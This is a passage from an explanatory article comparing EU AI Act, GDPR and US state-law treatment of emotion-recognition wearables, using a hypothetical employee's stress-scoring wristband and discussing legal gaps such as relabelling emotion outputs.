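These rules start at different times. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The duty to inform people began on 2 August 2026, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that this year's postponements didn't change most transparency duties. The high-risk rules were due on the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the ban on emotion inference. A model already on sale when the high-risk rules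 begin can stay on sale without meeting them unless its maker significantly changes the design.

About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. The power to enforce them began in August 2025 according to the think tank, or August 2026 according to the Commission, and both dates have passed.

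### Watches and wellness

A smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood would be high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The Commission's example is a watch that uses signals such as heart rate to detect whether someone is sad, curious, happy or bored, then suggests ways to feel better. The Commission calls this intrusive and says it doesn't matter whether only the wearer sees the results.

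This reading is provisional because it rests on draft guidelines, which the Commission published in May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance company's guide, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicted that the watch example would cause debate among makers of wearables.

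### Are inferred emotions specially protected?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. It prohibits processing "special" data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) point out in *EU law and emotion data* that emotions aren't on the list of special data. Biometric data is on it, but only when used to identify a person, so the prohibition usually doesn't cover software that looks for anger in a known employee's face.

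Under the GDPR, information about a person's physiological state is health data, so pulse, blood pressure and skin conductance get special protection. On this reading, the law protects a person's pulse data more strictly than the label "stressed" that a company infers from it.

Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga's claim that an inferred emotion never counts as special data seems too strong. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing special data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a reading of "depressed", or months of high stress scores, could count as health data because people could draw conclusions about the person's mental health, though a single reading of "amused" probably couldn't.

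The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and its use to be fair. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga doubt that emotion inference meets either requirement when an employer uses it to choose between candidates. They also point out that an employer must tell a candidate that it will infer emotions, and why, but needn't say which emotions it found. Candidates can request a copy of their personal data, which European regulators say includes inferences, but they have to know enough to ask.

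The main problem for employers is that workplace consent is weak. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that employees can hardly ever validly consent to their employer tracking their health through wearables. They added that the problem remains even if an outside company gives the employer only group figures.

### US state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on the state. Illinois passed the best-known biometric law in 2008, and Texas followed with a similar one. More recently, some states have protected neural data (measurements of the nervous system) and health data collected by ordinary companies.

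| State law, as passed | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face | Pulse, skin conductance and inferred emotions |
| Washington, 2023 | Consumers' health data, including vital signs | People acting as employees |
| Colorado, 2024 | Data from the brain or the nerves of the body, if used for identification | Employees, and data used only to infer mood |
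| California, 2024 | Data from the brain or the nerves of the body | Data inferred from non-neural signals |
| Montana, 2025 | Data from neurotechnology | Physical effects of nerve activity, such as breathing rate |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Data from the brain and spinal cord | Signals from the rest of the body, and employees |

Illinois's biometric privacy law is strong because it requires written permission and lets people sue, but it doesn't cover the data a wristband collects. It was written to protect people's identity, which doesn't help Ana, because her employer already knows who she is.

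The neural laws come closer, but whether they cover skin conductance could depend on their wording. Since the sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands, a lawyer could argue that the sensor measures the nervous system. The maker could reply that it measures sweat, which is only an effect of nerve activity. Montana's law excludes physical effects, which favours the maker, while California's wording leaves more room for argument. Both laws apply much more clearly to a headset that scores mood from brain activity. The same guess about a person's mood could therefore get more protection when it comes from a headset than from a wristband.

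California's general privacy law covers employees, and it treats inferences about someone's psychology as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. But for sensitive data, it mostly lets people limit certain uses rather than requiring companies to ask first.

In 2025, Illinois barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. That law doesn't apply to employers, whereas EU law bans emotion inference at work but allows it for medical uses. The Illinois law protects patients from bad diagnoses, but it also stops a careful therapist from using a tool that a client wants.

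### Ana's wristband in two versions

Suppose Ana buys one band for herself, and only she sees its readings. Her employer issues another, which sends "Stressed, 82" to her manager.

| Law | Only Ana sees the readings | Her manager sees them |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Doesn't apply | Applies, unless there is a genuine medical or safety reason |
| EU high-risk rules | Apply to the maker from December 2027, if the Commission keeps its draft reading | Make no difference, since the use is unlawful |
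| GDPR | The maker needs her explicit consent to handle her pulse data | Her consent would rarely count |
| Illinois biometric law | Doesn't cover pulse or sweat | Doesn't cover pulse or sweat |
| Washington health data law | The maker needs her consent for uses beyond the service she asked for | Doesn't protect her as an employee |
| California privacy law | She can see her data and limit some uses | She can see her data and limit some uses |

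If the private band does all its calculations on her wrist, the maker may hold no data for the privacy laws to regulate.

EU and Washington State law differ most on whether managers may view their employees' inferred emotions on a dashboard. EU law forbids it. Washington's law protects a worker from the company that sells her a watch, but not from her employer, who can dismiss her.

A third arrangement, in which the employer issues the band but only Ana sees the readings, is harder to classify. The wording of the EU's ban still seems to cover it. Yet the European Commission would let a call centre use emotion recognition to train an agent, provided that human resources staff never see the results and the results can't affect the agent's assessment or promotion. A private wellness band looks similar, although the Commission doesn't accept general stress monitoring as a health measure. An employer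 could avoid the risk of breaching the ban by giving staff money towards a watch of their choice.

### Where law and ethics part

The draft treatment of watches is stricter than the ethical arguments about power require, since nobody else sees the readings. Evidence that people defer to a label even when it is wrong partly supports this strictness. Requiring makers to document accuracy would help wearers decide how much to trust the label. But the Commission's example treats a band that keeps all its data on the wrist the same as one that uploads everything, despite the large ethical difference between them.

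Elsewhere the law is more lenient than the reasons given for it suggest. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing and border control as well as at work and in education. The final Act banned it only at work and in education, although a migrant in a border interview has far less power than Ana and much more to lose. In a 2025 consultation, several respondents asked for a ban in migration. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found no immediate need for one because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient, but those rules had not begun to apply, so such evidence could not yet exist.

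The AI Act's ban also depends on the kind of data used. A company that scores Ana's messages for resentment can expose or misjudge her as badly as one that uses data from a wristband, but the ban doesn't cover messages. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, better protects people such as delivery riders and drivers. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whatever the source.

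The law does not give Ana the final say on what she feels. Where emotion recognition is lawful, the operator has to tell her it is being used. The GDPR lets her ask for inaccurate data to be corrected, but the company can demand a reason to think the reading is wrong, and she may have only her own word to offer.

The largest gap in the ban may come from the label. A maker could replace "Stressed, 82" with "Activated, 82" and argue that the product reports a physical state, which the Act doesn't treat as an emotion. The new label would be an improvement on Ana's own screen, but it could make things worse on her manager's dashboard. He would probably still take it to mean that she was stressed, and the employer could argue that the ban no longer applied.
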